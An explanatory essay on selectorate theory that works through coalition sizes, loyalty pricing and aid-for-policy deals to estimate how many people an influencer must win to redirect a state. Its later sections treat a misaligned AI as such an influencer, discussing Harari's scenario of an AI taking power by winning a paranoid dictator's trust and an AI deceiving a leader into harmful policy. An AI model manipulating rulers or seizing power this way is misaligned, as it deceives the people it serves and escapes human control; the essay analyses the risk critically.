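# Selectorate theory and how many people an influencer must win to redirect a state

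## The selectorate and the winning coalition

Selectorate theory is an account of how rulers stay in office. Four political scientists, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, developed it from the late 1990s onwards. They argue that much of what a ruler does, from how heavily she taxes to whether she builds schools or pays off generals, depends on how many people's support she needs. That number is in the tens of millions in some states and may be below ten in others.

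The same number is a starting point for estimating how many people an influencer would have to win over to change what a state does. An influencer is any party outside the ruler's circle of supporters that tries to change the state's policy, such as a foreign government that wants a military base, a company that pays bribes for a contract, a lobby, or an AI system. Among AI systems, the worrying case is a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

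Selectorate theory can estimate how many people an influencer must win over because it assumes that leaders want to keep their jobs. A leader needs to hold office to achieve her other goals, so she will do what keeps her necessary supporters content and can neglect nearly everyone else. An influencer must win over these same supporters. It can learn the names and debts of ten people, but to win over thirty million it needs something closer to an election campaign. People who accept the count still disagree about whether a low one makes a state easy to redirect.

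### Residents, selectorate and coalition

The theory sorts the people of a state into nested groups. The largest is the residents (N), everyone who lives there. The selectorate (S) is the residents who have an institutional say in choosing the leader, and so a chance of joining the winning coalition (W). The winning coalition is the smallest group of selectorate members whose support keeps the leader in office.

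*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the four authors' main book, defines the selectorate by the qualities that a state's institutions require of the people who choose its leaders. The same qualities make people eligible for the benefits that the leader hands out. *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2013) lists lineage, special skills or knowledge, wealth, gender and age as typical examples. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives an extreme case. When Richard I of England died in April 1199, the choice among three candidates for the throne fell to 197 barons and the pope, who made up the entire selectorate of 198 people.

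Every member of the selectorate (S) has some chance of joining the winning coalition (W). The 2003 book puts that chance as high as 50 percent in democracies. Where W is tiny and S is huge, the chance is close to zero, so existing supporters are wary of deserting the leader who picked them.

W is a threshold that institutions set, and using it as a head count means accepting the model's simplifications. A leader could keep more supporters than she needs, but she would have to reward them all, so in the model she stops at W. The model also gives every member of the selectorate equal weight, so a general counts as much as a clerk, and it leaves little room for residents outside the selectorate. Gallagher and Hanson explain that in the 2003 version these residents can hurt a ruler only by working less when taxes climb too high; Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added the possibility of revolution.

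### What supporters get

Leaders keep their supporters by spending money on private goods or public goods. Private goods are rewards that only coalition members receive, such as contracts, posts for relatives, bribes and protection from the law. Public goods, such as security, roads, public health and the rule of law, reach every resident.

Most real policies mix public and private benefits. An army protects everybody, but it also enriches the company that sells it boots, and the size of that private benefit depends on whether the contract is put out to open bidding or given to a friend of the minister. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, take a subtler example from the political scientist Robert Bates. Many African governments bought all their farmers' crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price,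 and offered cheap loans, seed and fertiliser to keep production up. Higher prices would have helped every farmer, while subsidies let the government choose which farmers to help.

The same 2002 paper illustrates most of the theory's intuition with a small numerical example. A leader has $1,000 to spend. She can divide it among her supporters or spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100, which they prefer to the public good. If she needs a hundred supporters, each would get only $10, so they prefer the public good.

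The switch comes at fifty supporters, where an equal share of the money is exactly $20. The number of residents plays no part in the decision. Suppose the country has 1,000 of them. The public good would then produce $20,000 of benefit for an outlay of $1,000, and a leader with ten supporters would still turn it down, because 990 of the people who would gain from it cannot remove her. No one in the example is wicked or stupid. Raise W from ten to a hundred, leave everyone's character alone, and the same leader builds the road. (In the full model she mixes both kinds of goods, and the mix shifts gradually as W grows.)

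Bueno de Mesquita and Smith apply this reasoning to companies and sports federations as well as states, and in one of their cases the payments come from an outsider. In the Carnegie Council's *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the transcript of a talk by the two men, Smith describes how FIFA, the governing body of world football, awarded the World Cup. The tournament had a budget of about $4 billion, and a bidder needed 12 votes on the executive committee to host it. Smith repeated an allegation from the BBC programme *Panorama* that the going bribe for one vote was about $800,000. If that figure is right, a majority cost about $9.6 million, or roughly a quarter of one percent of the tournament's budget.

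### From a paper on war to a handbook for dictators

The word "selectorate" is older than the theory. Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, trace the concept to Susan Shirk's 1993 study of economic reform in China, in which the preferences of the selectorate's members matter a great deal. The four authors kept the concept but gave all members the same tastes for public and private goods, so only the sizes of the selectorate and the winning coalition matter in their model. Hanson and Gallagher consider this a serious loss.

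Early work on the theory studied war. In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) tried to explain several findings about democracies and war, the best known being that democracies rarely fight one another. They argued that leaders with large coalitions survive by succeeding at policy, so once at war they put in extra resources, which gives them a military advantage over autocrats. The 2002 paper turned this into a general model of how any leader divides money between public and private goods. The next year, *The Logic of Political Survival* extended the model to economic growth, corruption, foreign intervention and many other subjects, with statistical tests throughout.

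*The Dictator's Handbook* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2011), the popular version of the theory, advises rulers to depend on as few people as possible, draw them from as large a pool as possible, tax heavily, pay their supporters, and never favour the public at their supporters' expense. In *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), a Growth Lab transcript of a session at Harvard, Bueno de Mesquita describes newer findings that leaders gradually learn whom they can trust and spend less on the coalition the longer they last.

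### Real states on the scale

The United States is near the large end of the range. Its selectorate is all eligible voters. On the size of the winning coalition, Smith said in the 2011 talk that about 35 million votes are enough to win the presidency. The 2001 article counts Bill Clinton's 1992 coalition as either the roughly 43 percent of voters who backed him or only as many of them as he needed to beat George Bush's 38 percent. The size of W therefore depends on which supporters are counted, even when the returns are public.

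The size of the winning coalition also depends on electoral rules. In a two-party parliament where each district elects one member, a prime minister needs half the seats, and each of her party's members needs half the votes in their district. About a quarter of the voters can therefore keep her in office, if they live in the right districts.

The Soviet Union shows how a one-party state can combine a very large S with a small W. The 2001 article counts nearly the whole electorate as the selectorate, since almost any citizen had some chance, however small, of rising to political prominence. This suited the leadership, which could replace a disloyal official from an enormous pool. But the 2002 paper, by the same team, describes the selectorate of a single-party system as the party's members, a much smaller group. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later addressed this by splitting the concept into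 the nominal selectorate, which has a legal say, and the real selectorate, which does the choosing. In the Soviet Union, the nominal selectorate was every adult who could vote yes or no to the party's candidate, and the real selectorate was the party's voting members. The winning coalition was the even smaller group inside the party that picked the candidates and controlled policy.

North Korea is the standard example of a family regime. All adults vote, but in elections that decide nothing. Hanson and Gallagher describe the coalition as relatives of the ruler, party elites and military officials. Smith told an audience in 2011 that he and his colleague had asked around about its size, and that people were arguing over whether seven or eight individuals really mattered. Their book from the same year allows for as many as a couple of hundred. These figures differ by a factor of about 25, so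 the counts are rough. The comparison with the United States still holds, since 35 million is 175,000 times as many as 200, but an error that large could change the conclusion for states in the middle of the scale.

India's prime minister formally needs a huge coalition, but the 2001 article points out that in many constituencies a local patron can deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders have to satisfy a few patrons instead of many voters. The article finds the same pattern in Boss Tweed's New York, Mayor Daley's Chicago and Mexico under the PRI, the party that governed it until 2000. The people worth winning in such places number in the hundreds or thousands, which an influencer could not tell from the official election returns.

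The four authors have always admitted that S and W are hard to estimate. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, casts doubt on the usefulness of both concepts in autocracies where no working institution governs how power changes hands.

### Whom an influencer can try to win

The number of people an influencer must win over to get a policy adopted depends on whether the influencer targets the leader, enough supporters to replace the leader, or the selectorate at large.

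The leader already controls the policy, so she can sell a concession by adopting the policy the outsider wants, against her residents' wishes, in return for money or other help. Bueno de Mesquita described foreign aid to dictators this way in the 2011 talk. The donor gets its policy, the dictator uses the aid to satisfy the few people who keep him in office, and the residents put up with the result. Counting only the leader is therefore a little misleading, because the influencer deals with one person but must give her enough to keep W people content afterwards.

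An influencer who cannot persuade the leader may back a challenger, a rival who offers supporters a better deal. In the 2002 paper, a challenger succeeds exactly when he draws enough people out of the leader's coalition to leave her with fewer than W and assembles at least W supporters of his own. Suppose that S is 1,000, W is ten, and the leader has exactly ten supporters. One defection leaves her with nine, one too few. The challenger then needs nine more backers, whom he can find among the 990 members of the selectorate outside her coalition. If she had twelve supporters, he would need three defectors and seven others, which is again ten people in total.

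Counting the people an influencer must win assumes that the leader does not respond. According to the 2001 article, she falls only if she cannot quickly replace the people who desert her, so bribing a single general may only lead her to appoint another. Bueno de Mesquita said in the 2022 session that rational leaders spend much of their time anticipating threats, and that they respond with repression or changes of policy. An influencer might therefore get the policy it wants just by making a defection look likely, but it might equally provoke a purge of the people it had bribed.

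An influencer who targets the selectorate at large must change what a great many people want, or whom they favour. In a democracy this is ordinary campaigning, and W overstates how many people the influencer must persuade, because it includes those who already prefer the challenger. If a challenger trails 52 to 48 among a hundred voters, he needs 51 votes to win, but an influencer on his side has to change only three minds. Bueno de Mesquita made a similar point about American parties, which mostly compete for the independent voters in the middle. In a state with rigged elections the same persuasion achieves far less, because ordinary members of the selectorate do not decide who rules. They matter there mainly as the pool from which a leader, or her challenger, can recruit replacement supporters.

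## How coalition size sets the price of loyalty

How much a leader must pay her supporters depends on what a challenger could offer them and whether they would believe him. She must pay a general more if he trusts a rival's promise of a better post than if he expects the rival to drop him after the coup. Selectorate theory models this as a game and solves for the least a leader can spend on her supporters and still keep office, for any size of winning coalition (W) and selectorate (S).

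### The two offers

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) has the version that is easiest to work through with numbers. In each round, the leader names a coalition of W people and proposes an amount of public goods for everybody (g) and of private goods for each supporter (z). The challenger also names W people, at least one of whom must come from the leader's coalition, and makes a rival proposal. Every member of the selectorate then picks one of the two. The winner carries out their proposal, and the next round begins. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) use the same order of moves but a simpler public good, which the government either buys or doesn't.

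Leader and challenger bid with the same public money. Some of it (R) comes in however little the residents work, as oil revenue and foreign aid do. The rest is tax, which grows with public goods, because people who are healthy, informed and able to travel produce more. In the numerical examples, tax revenue is N × r × √g, where N is the number of residents and r is the tax rate. If a unit of public goods costs p, a proposal is affordable when

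R + N × r × √g ≥ p × g + W × z

The size of the winning coalition, W, acts as the price of private goods. Giving every supporter one more unit costs 30 if the leader has 30 supporters and 5,000 if she has 5,000, while the price of public goods stays at p regardless of coalition size.

The budget that the leader does not spend makes up her discretionary resources. She wants above all to stay in office, and after that to keep as much of the budget as she can. The challenger gets nothing unless he wins, so she has to guard against an offer from him to spend the whole budget.

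### How many defectors a challenger needs

In the 2008 version, the leader loses power if any one of her W supporters chooses the challenger. Under the 2002 paper's rule, the challenger must also have at least W backers of his own, much as some parliaments can dismiss a prime minister only by electing a successor.

Suppose the leader has exactly the W supporters she needs, so that a single defection leaves her short. The other S − W members of the selectorate are outside her coalition. If W is no more than half of S, the challenger can take one defector and fill the other W − 1 places with outsiders. If W is more than half of S, all the outsiders together leave him 2W − S supporters short, and he has to take that many from the leader. The minimum number of defectors is therefore 1 or 2W − S, whichever is larger.

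A challenger needs W backers in total, where W is the size of the winning coalition. With a selectorate of 1,000 and a W of 501, he needs two defectors and all 499 outsiders. With a W of 600, he needs 200 defectors and all 400 outsiders. In the model, outsiders always prefer the challenger because the leader gives them no private goods. Real outsiders may dislike him or stay at home, so an influencer who counts only defectors will underestimate how many people they must win over.

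The figure of 200 also assumes that a leader who needs 600 supporters pays all 600. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that she can spend less by paying just enough people to keep the challenger from reaching 600. If she pays 401 of the 1,000 people in the selectorate, only 599 remain for him, though a single defector can then bring her down. Once W exceeds half of S, raising it further therefore shrinks the group she pays and makes her rely more on private goods, the reverse of what happens below half. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think systems that require such supermajorities are rare, and they concentrate on states where W is at most about half of S.

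The count changes again if a challenger can remove the leader without building his own coalition. In that case, selectorate theory predicts that the leader will recruit more supporters than she needs, so that the challenger has to turn several of them instead of one.

### Why a defector will probably lose his place

Suppose a supporter defects and the challenger wins. In the first round, the new leader delivers what he promised. He then forms a permanent coalition, which may not include the defector.

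In the model, this results from affinity, which is any personal reason for a leader to prefer one supporter to another, such as friendship, shared ethnicity or ideology. The present leader has already chosen her coalition, so everyone knows whom she likes, but nobody knows whom the challenger will like once he is in office, and every possible ranking is equally likely. Each member of the selectorate therefore has a W/S chance of being among his W favourites. With a W of 300 and an S of 10,000, that chance is 3 percent, and helping him into power does not improve it.

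Even extremely weak affinity can have this effect, because supporters are otherwise interchangeable in the model and a slight preference determines whom a new leader keeps. The challenger cannot credibly promise the defector a permanent place, since no court will enforce the promise and the challenger has no reason to honour it after winning.

The loyalty norm is the tendency of supporters to stay loyal when the winning coalition (W) is small relative to the selectorate (S). It gets stronger when W falls, or when S grows, since a new leader then has more people to choose from. The 2002 paper concludes that leaders most prefer an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections.

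### The survival constraint

A supporter deciding whether to defect compares two streams of rewards. Let v(g) be the value he puts on public goods and u(z) the value he puts on private goods. If he stays, he gets v(g) + u(z) in this round and every later one.

If he defects, he gets the challenger's best offer in this round, v(ĝ) + u(ẑ), where ĝ and ẑ are the amounts the challenger can provide by spending the whole budget. From the next round on, the new leader behaves as the old one did. The defector still gets the public goods, worth v(g), but he has only a W/S chance of getting the private goods, so they are worth (W/S) × u(z) to him on average.

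Future rewards count for less than present ones, by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, a reward in the next round is worth half as much as the same reward now, and a reward in the round after that is worth a quarter. Receiving the same reward in every future round is worth δ/(1 − δ) times as much as receiving it once now, which for a δ of 0.5 is exactly one.

Future public goods drop out of the comparison, because the supporter gets them whether he defects or not. The leader survives if

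v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)

The right-hand side is the most a challenger can offer today. The left-hand side is what the leader offers today plus a loyalty bonus, which is the future private goods a supporter would risk by defecting, multiplied by the chance of losing them. The larger the bonus, the less the leader has to offer now. She chooses the mix of public and private goods that meets the constraint and leaves her the most money.

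Two parts of the bonus shrink as W grows: the chance of losing a place, 1 − W/S, and the value of that place, because a large coalition receives mainly public goods, which reach everyone anyway. The bonus also depends on patience. If supporters cared only about today, δ would be zero and the leader would have to match the challenger's offer in full. Patient supporters give more weight to the private income they might lose, so the leader can give them less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that this differs from much of the literature on cooperation, in which patience usually helps people reach a better result.

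### A case with 300 supporters

*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) restates the game and works out an example in a country of 10,000 residents, all in the selectorate. A unit of public goods costs 200, and the government has 1,000 of income besides taxes. People value each kind of good at the square root of its amount, so they need four times as much of it to be twice as satisfied. The paper gives δ as 0.55 and r as 0.5, but its results follow from its equations only if δ is 0.5 and r is 0.55, so it seems to have swapped the two values.

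When W is 300, a challenger who spends the whole budget can provide 602 units of public goods and 52 units of private goods for each backer. The square roots are about 24.5 and 7.2, so his offer is worth 31.7 in the first round. In each later round, a defector can expect 352 units of public goods, worth 18.8, and a 3 percent chance of 43 units of private goods, worth about 0.2 on average. With a δ of 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as one round, so defecting is worth 31.7 + 19.0, or 50.7.

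The leader provides 352 units of public goods and 43 units of private goods per supporter from the start, which together are worth 25.35 a round to each supporter. She can promise both for as long as she rules, so the whole stream is worth twice that, or 50.7. The challenger's offer is worth the same, so the supporter is indifferent between them. In the model, a tied supporter stays with the leader, because the leader could always add a little more and the challenger has no money left.

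Her government collects about 104,200. Public goods cost her about 70,400 and private goods about 13,000, which leaves her with 20,780.

Changing only S shows how much of this money she keeps because the selectorate is large. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 residents belonged to it, a defector would have a 30 percent chance of a permanent place under the new leader. To retain her supporters, she would have to raise each one's private goods from 43 to about 49 units and provide more public goods, leaving her about 16,700.

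### Thirty, 300 and 5,000 supporters

The same equations give the leader's cheapest safe offer for other coalition sizes. The first row of the table could represent a family dictatorship, and the last row a democracy in which half of the selectorate keeps the leader in office.

| Supporters needed (W) | Chance of a place under a new leader (W/S) | Public goods | Private goods per supporter | Leader keeps |
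|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% | 229 | 347 | 28,026 |
| 300 | 3% | 352 | 43 | 20,780 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 717 | 0.6 | 1,780 |

Public goods roughly triple from the top row to the bottom. Even a leader who cared about nobody would provide 189 units in this example, because up to that point public goods bring in more tax than they cost. The leader with thirty supporters provides only 40 units more than that, and the leader with 5,000 provides 528 more.

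The private goods column shows what each supporter receives. A small coalition costs the leader a lot per supporter but little in total. Each of thirty supporters gets more than 500 times as much as each of 5,000, yet the thirty together cost her only about 10,400 in private goods. Three hundred supporters cost her about 13,000, although each gets only an eighth as much as one of the thirty.

The last column shows the leader's discretionary resources. She keeps a third of all revenue with thirty supporters, a fifth with 300 and about 1 percent with 5,000. Most of the difference comes from the loyalty norm. A challenger to the leader with thirty supporters could promise each backer 1,125 units of private goods for one round, more than three times what she pays, along with more public goods than she provides. Her supporters would still have no reason to leave, because they would be trading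 a secure income for a 0.3 percent chance of having one after that round.

With 5,000 supporters, a defector has an even chance of a permanent place in the challenger's coalition, but that place is worth little. The challenger's best offer is 751 units of public goods and 0.3 units of private goods per supporter. The leader has to nearly match this offer, so she spends almost everything she collects.

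As W grows, a supporter's satisfaction falls and then rises. Measured as the sum of the square roots of the two kinds of goods, it is 33.8 per round with thirty supporters, 25.3 with 300 and 27.6 with 5,000. At first, additional members dilute the private goods. Later, the loyalty norm weakens so much that the leader has to spend more on everyone. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example, which uses slightly different numbers, satisfaction is lowest at 377 supporters.

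The leader, by contrast, always prefers a smaller coalition. The 2002 paper uses this difference to explain how a king and his court can fall out. While the court is small, both want to keep it small. Once it has grown past the size at which courtiers are worst off, further growth benefits them but hurts the king.

### What the leader can do with the money she keeps

The leader can spend her discretionary resources on a palace, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that she can also protect herself by holding them in reserve to compensate supporters in a crisis. This is a conjecture added to the model, in which the leader always survives and never needs a reserve. By 2008, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith were treating discretionary resources as a convenient measure of how secure a leader is.

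A leader could spend this reserve to keep supporters whom an influencer is trying to buy. If the leader with thirty supporters divided her reserve among them, each would get 934 units of private goods on top of the 347 they already have. With 300 supporters, each would get 69 more units, and with 5,000, about a third of a unit. The smallest coalition therefore has the fewest people for an influencer to approach, but its leader can raise each supporter's pay the most.

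The leader can draw on the reserve to outbid an influencer only if she learns of the outside money early enough. In the game, she moves first, cannot revise her offer, and pays just enough to make her least attached supporter indifferent, so any unforeseen outside money for the challenger would win him over. Secrecy and speed may therefore matter to an influencer as much as the size of the bribe, although the model has no spies or delays and cannot be used to estimate the effect of either.

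How money from outsiders is divided also depends on W. Suppose oil revenue or foreign aid adds 10,000 to the budget in the example. A challenger can then promise more, so the leader has to raise her offer. With thirty supporters she keeps about 7,200 of the extra 10,000, which helps explain why such a leader might sell a policy concession. With 5,000 supporters she keeps about 460, and nearly all the rest goes to public goods and her coalition's pay.

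### What the model assumes

These prices rest on simplifications, some of which matter more to an influencer than to a political scientist comparing average states. In the model, all supporters count equally and receive equal pay. In a real state, the leader would presumably pay more to a colonel whose battalion guards the palace than to a deputy minister of fisheries, so the average price of a supporter would be a poor guide to the colonel's.

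In the model, a leader's coalition is also fixed as soon as she takes office. Her supporters are then certain of their places, which makes the loyalty bonus as large as it can be. If they feared a purge as much under her as under a rival, there would be no bonus, and she would have to match the challenger's full offer.

*Political Life Cycles*, published by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita in January 2026, revises the theory so that the leader settles her coalition over time, replacing people she distrusts as she finds them out. A supporter who has lasted for years can therefore be fairly sure of staying, and she needs fewer benefits to keep his loyalty. Data from 165 countries between 1970 and 2019 fit this pattern, with total benefits, public goods and freedoms all declining over a leader's tenure. The paper describes these changes as small compared with the differences between institutions,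 so W still matters more than tenure.

In the model so far, only members of the selectorate can remove the leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add residents who may rebel, and whose chance of success rises with public goods such as a free press and freedom of assembly. In their example, the threat is serious only for coalitions of between 39 and 662 people. Leaders with smaller coalitions provide too few public goods for rebels to organise, and those with larger ones provide enough to keep residents content. Within that range, the leader has to depart from her cheapest offer. She cuts public goods to make a revolt harder if her coalition has up to 494 people, and increases them to make it less attractive if her coalition is larger. The survival constraint alone would therefore give the wrong price for many middle-sized coalitions.

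Finally, the model assumes that the leader, her challenger and each supporter know W, S and how much money there is to spend. But in an autocracy without working rules of succession, a supporter may not know how many others must defect before the leader falls. The 2002 model also requires each supporter whose choice could affect the outcome to act as if it will. This rules out a situation in which everyone stays loyal only because nobody expects anyone else to defect. A dictator whose officers distrust one another might stay in power this way while paying them less than the model requires.

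## The case that states with small coalitions are the easiest to redirect

A leader who depends on thirty people can adopt a policy that almost everyone else in the country hates, as long as those thirty stay loyal. An influencer who wants the policy can give her the money to keep them loyal. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory of foreign aid, which builds on this idea, is the fullest argument that states with small winning coalitions (W) are easy to redirect. The historian Yuval Noah Harari reaches a similar conclusion about AI without counting supporters. He thinks an AI could take over a dictatorship by winning the dictator's trust.

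### Aid in exchange for policy

*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2007) models such a deal between the leaders of two countries. The donor's leader wants something from the other country that would please her own voters, such as a military base or a lower tariff on their exports. The other country's residents oppose it. (If they favoured it, their leader would probably do it without being paid.) So the donor pays that leader enough to make up for the harm the policy does to her supporters, but not to other residents.

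Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009) argue in *A Political Economy of Aid* that a leader's willingness to trade policy for aid depends on how easily she can compensate her supporters. If her coalition is small, she can pass some of the aid on to its members as private goods. If she has millions of supporters, an unpopular policy harms all of them, and she would have to improve something else for all of them.

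Egypt is the standard example. It made peace with Israel, a concession the United States valued highly, and it receives a lot of aid. Most African governments have less valuable concessions to offer and receive relatively little, Bueno de Mesquita writes in *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models*. He adds that even the Scandinavian countries, which have a reputation for altruism, give disproportionately to small dictatorships and seem to get trade concessions in return.

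In his account, these deals benefit three of the four groups they affect. The donor's voters get a policy they like, their leader becomes a little more likely to win re-election, and the recipient's leader gets money that helps her stay in power. Since both governments gain, neither has a reason to stop. The recipient's residents give up a policy they preferred, and the leader who sold it becomes harder to remove. The 2007 paper offers this as the reason many people in poor countries hate the United States and also want to live there.

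This account also offers a different explanation of why aid has done so little for the poor. If donors are buying policy, it makes sense for them to give small sums to corrupt governments, since such governments sell cheaply and donors pay no more than they have to. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, argue that two economists' explanations fail to account for why donors have kept doing this for decades. William Easterly blames recipient governments for diverting the money, and Jeffrey Sachs blames donors for giving too little. In *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that donors choose thieving governments "exactly because they will sell out their people for their own political security" (quoted in Angry Bear's blog review, *The Dictators Handbook*).

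### The price of a concession

The imaginary country of 10,000 residents, whose leader needs 30, 300 or 5,000 supporters, shows roughly how fast the price rises with W. The figures below come from applying Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's argument to that country, not from either of their aid papers.

Suppose a concession lowers every resident's satisfaction by a small amount, c, in each round. (For scale, supporters in the example get 25 to 34 units a round.) A challenger promises to cancel the concession as soon as he takes over. Supporters expect him to revive it later, as any new leader in the model would, but they would still avoid the loss for one round. To keep them, the leader must improve her own offer by c.

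She can add private goods or public goods, and she chooses the cheapest mix. At that point a little more satisfaction costs the same whichever she adds, so the cost of public goods is enough to work out the price. People value public goods at the square root of their amount, g, so raising satisfaction by c takes about 2√g × c more units. At 200 each, these cost 400√g × c. They also bring in 5,500c of extra tax. The least the leader would accept for the concession is therefore about

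(400√g − 5,500) × c

For the leader's 229, 352 and 717 units of public goods, this gives the prices in the second column of the table.

| Supporters needed (W) | Leader's lowest price | Challenger's lowest price | Share of the loss that other residents get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 560c | 2,000c | 4% |
| 300 | 2,000c | 4,300c | 28% |
| 5,000 | 5,200c | 5,500c | 92% |

As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue, the leader with a small coalition is the cheapest to redirect, but the price rises far more slowly than W. Going from thirty supporters to 5,000 multiplies W by 167 and the price by only about nine, because the leader with 5,000 supporters compensates them mostly with public goods, which serve all of them at once. Her price is about 1c per supporter, against almost 19c for the leader with thirty. An influencer who scaled up the price for thirty supporters in proportion to W would expect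 to pay the leader with 5,000 about eighteen times too much.

The last column shows the share of their losses from the policy that residents outside the coalition get back. With thirty supporters, they get back only 4 percent, because nearly all the compensation consists of private goods. With 5,000, better public goods make up for 92 percent of their losses.

Even the supporters do not recover all of their loss. Each of the thirty recovers only about half, because higher private pay also helps keep them loyal by giving them more to lose if they defect. Each of the 5,000 recovers about 97 percent, because private pay matters so little in the larger coalition.

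These prices depend on what the challenger promises. If supporters believed he would cancel the concession for good, all the leader's prices would roughly double, and the comparison between them would stay the same. The challenger could also offer to sell the concession himself. He would gain if the payment more than compensated his own backers, and the third column of the table gives the amount it would have to exceed. A leader with thirty supporters can therefore charge anything between 560c and 2,000c and keep whatever she gets above 560c, without any rival wanting the same deal. With 5,000 supporters the range is narrow, so the leader has little to gain from selling even when the outsider can afford her price.

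### Who buys and who sells

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predict that a leader is more likely to receive aid if she has few resources, a small coalition and a large selectorate (S). Among leaders who do receive aid, they predict that the amount is larger for those with more resources, a larger coalition and a smaller selectorate. These predictions are consistent because donors look for leaders whose policy concessions are cheap, and have to pay more when they buy from a leader whose concessions are expensive.

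The same is true in the example country. If only 1,000 of its 10,000 residents belonged to the selectorate, the leader with 300 supporters would need about 2,500c instead of 2,000c, because a defector would have a better chance of a place in the challenger's coalition. If the leader with thirty supporters had an extra 10,000 of oil revenue, her price would rise from 560c to about 630c. She would already be paying her supporters more to match a richer challenger, so each further unit of satisfaction would cost her more.

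A buyer with a larger coalition can also pay more for a concession. Suppose the concession gives every resident of the donor country a small benefit, b, that would lapse if their leader fell. She can then cut other spending by about 5,200b and still keep her supporters' loyalty if she has 5,000 of them, but by only 560b if she has thirty. A leader with 5,000 supporters could therefore profit from buying a policy from a leader with thirty, in an otherwise identical country, even if it hurt each resident there nine times as much as it helped each resident at home. If their coalitions were the same size, they could make a deal only if the policy did more good than harm. Aid should therefore flow from rich democracies to poor autocracies, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that aid from wealthy countries between 1960 and 2001 followed this pattern.

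The same ratio works against a buyer whose coalition is smaller than the seller's. An autocrat with thirty supporters who wanted a concession from the leader with 5,000 would pay for it only if it helped his residents at least nine times as much as it hurt hers. This limit does not apply to a company or an AI system, which has no voters or generals of its own to satisfy. Such an influencer needs to consider only the seller's price, which is lower in the small-coalition state.

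The kind of help the influencer wants also matters. In a formal model by Kazuto Ohtsuki, donors who want concessions that benefit only themselves buy them from less democratic governments. When donors need a partner to work hard at a joint operation that benefits several countries, they do better with a more democratic government, because its leader has less incentive to divert the money. An autocrat may therefore sell a vote or a treaty signature cheaply but be a poor choice for anything that takes years of honest effort.

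### Winning the trust of one autocrat

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, Harari describes a dictatorship as a network in which all information flows to one centre and all orders come from it. Whoever controls the person at the centre controls the state. He argues that this person has always had more to fear from his own staff than from the public. No Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but generals, provincial governors, wives and cousins murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them.

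Harari sees a powerful AI as another subordinate of this kind, one the ruler has no hope of controlling. In a passage of *Nexus* that the Reddit user katxwoods posted, he calls dictators probably the weakest spot in humanity's defences against AI. He writes that the easiest way for an AI to seize power would be by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". Tiberius, who ruled Rome from 14 to 37 CE, withdrew to Capri in 26 and left much of the capital's business to Sejanus, the commander of his guard. Sejanus controlled much of the information that reached Tiberius and used the emperor's suspicions to get rid of rivals. An AI system that summarised a modern ruler's intelligence reports would be in a similar position.

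Rulers have a reason to put an AI system there. In Harari's account, the Soviet Union made bad economic decisions partly because officials at the centre could not process all the information they collected. AI might be able to, which would make centralised rule more efficient. But the AI would still make mistakes, and a dictatorship has no free press, independent courts or real elections to correct them.

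In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he contrasts this with the United States. An AI that learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large corporations and campaign groups. In an authoritarian state, it would have to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual".

Harari thinks democracies are at risk from AI too. In the same interview he warns that bots posing as people could make it impossible for citizens to hold a political conversation, and he wants governments to ban them. Such bots could do a democracy great harm, but an influencer who wants one particular policy would still have to get it through all the institutions on Harari's list.

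His evidence is mostly historical anecdotes, which show that courtiers can capture a ruler but give little indication of how often they try and fail. Sejanus is a mixed example, because he had enormous influence over Tiberius for several years, but in 31 Tiberius lost confidence in him and had him executed.

Paranoia may also protect a ruler, because one who suspects everyone could well suspect the AI or the engineers who built it. Harari says that manipulating a paranoid dictator would be as easy for an AI as "stealing candy from a baby", but he has also said that the only missing ingredient is for the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough, which seems a major condition. His argument is strongest for a ruler who already relies on an AI system and trusts it more than he trusts his generals.

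### Buying a leader and deceiving one

Both arguments depend on the leader's freedom to adopt policies that hardly anyone else wants. The example country gives a rough measure of this freedom. Suppose an AI system misleads the leader into adopting a harmful policy, and nobody pays her for it. Her supporters complain, and she uses her discretionary resources to keep their support.

A leader with thirty supporters could compensate each of them for a loss of about 35 units of satisfaction, roughly everything they now get from her. With 300 supporters, she could cover a loss of about 8 units each, or a third of what they get. With 5,000, she could cover only a third of a unit each, or about 1 percent. A misled autocrat could therefore follow bad advice for years if she noticed her supporters' complaints and paid them in time, whereas a misled prime minister would have very little room for error.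 The prime minister's voters might still have to wait for an election to remove her.

In an aid deal, the leader knows what she is selling, who is buying it and what she will lose by selling it. She can refuse, ask for more, or sell the next concession to someone else. The buyer gets one policy and may have to keep paying for it.

The buyer in such a deal may well be the one deceived, if anyone is. Luongo's *Strategic Signaling in Aid Bargaining* models governments that already agree with a donor but pretend not to, so that the donor will pay them for a policy they would have adopted anyway. The pretence works when governments lose little by lying and the donor cares a great deal about the policy.

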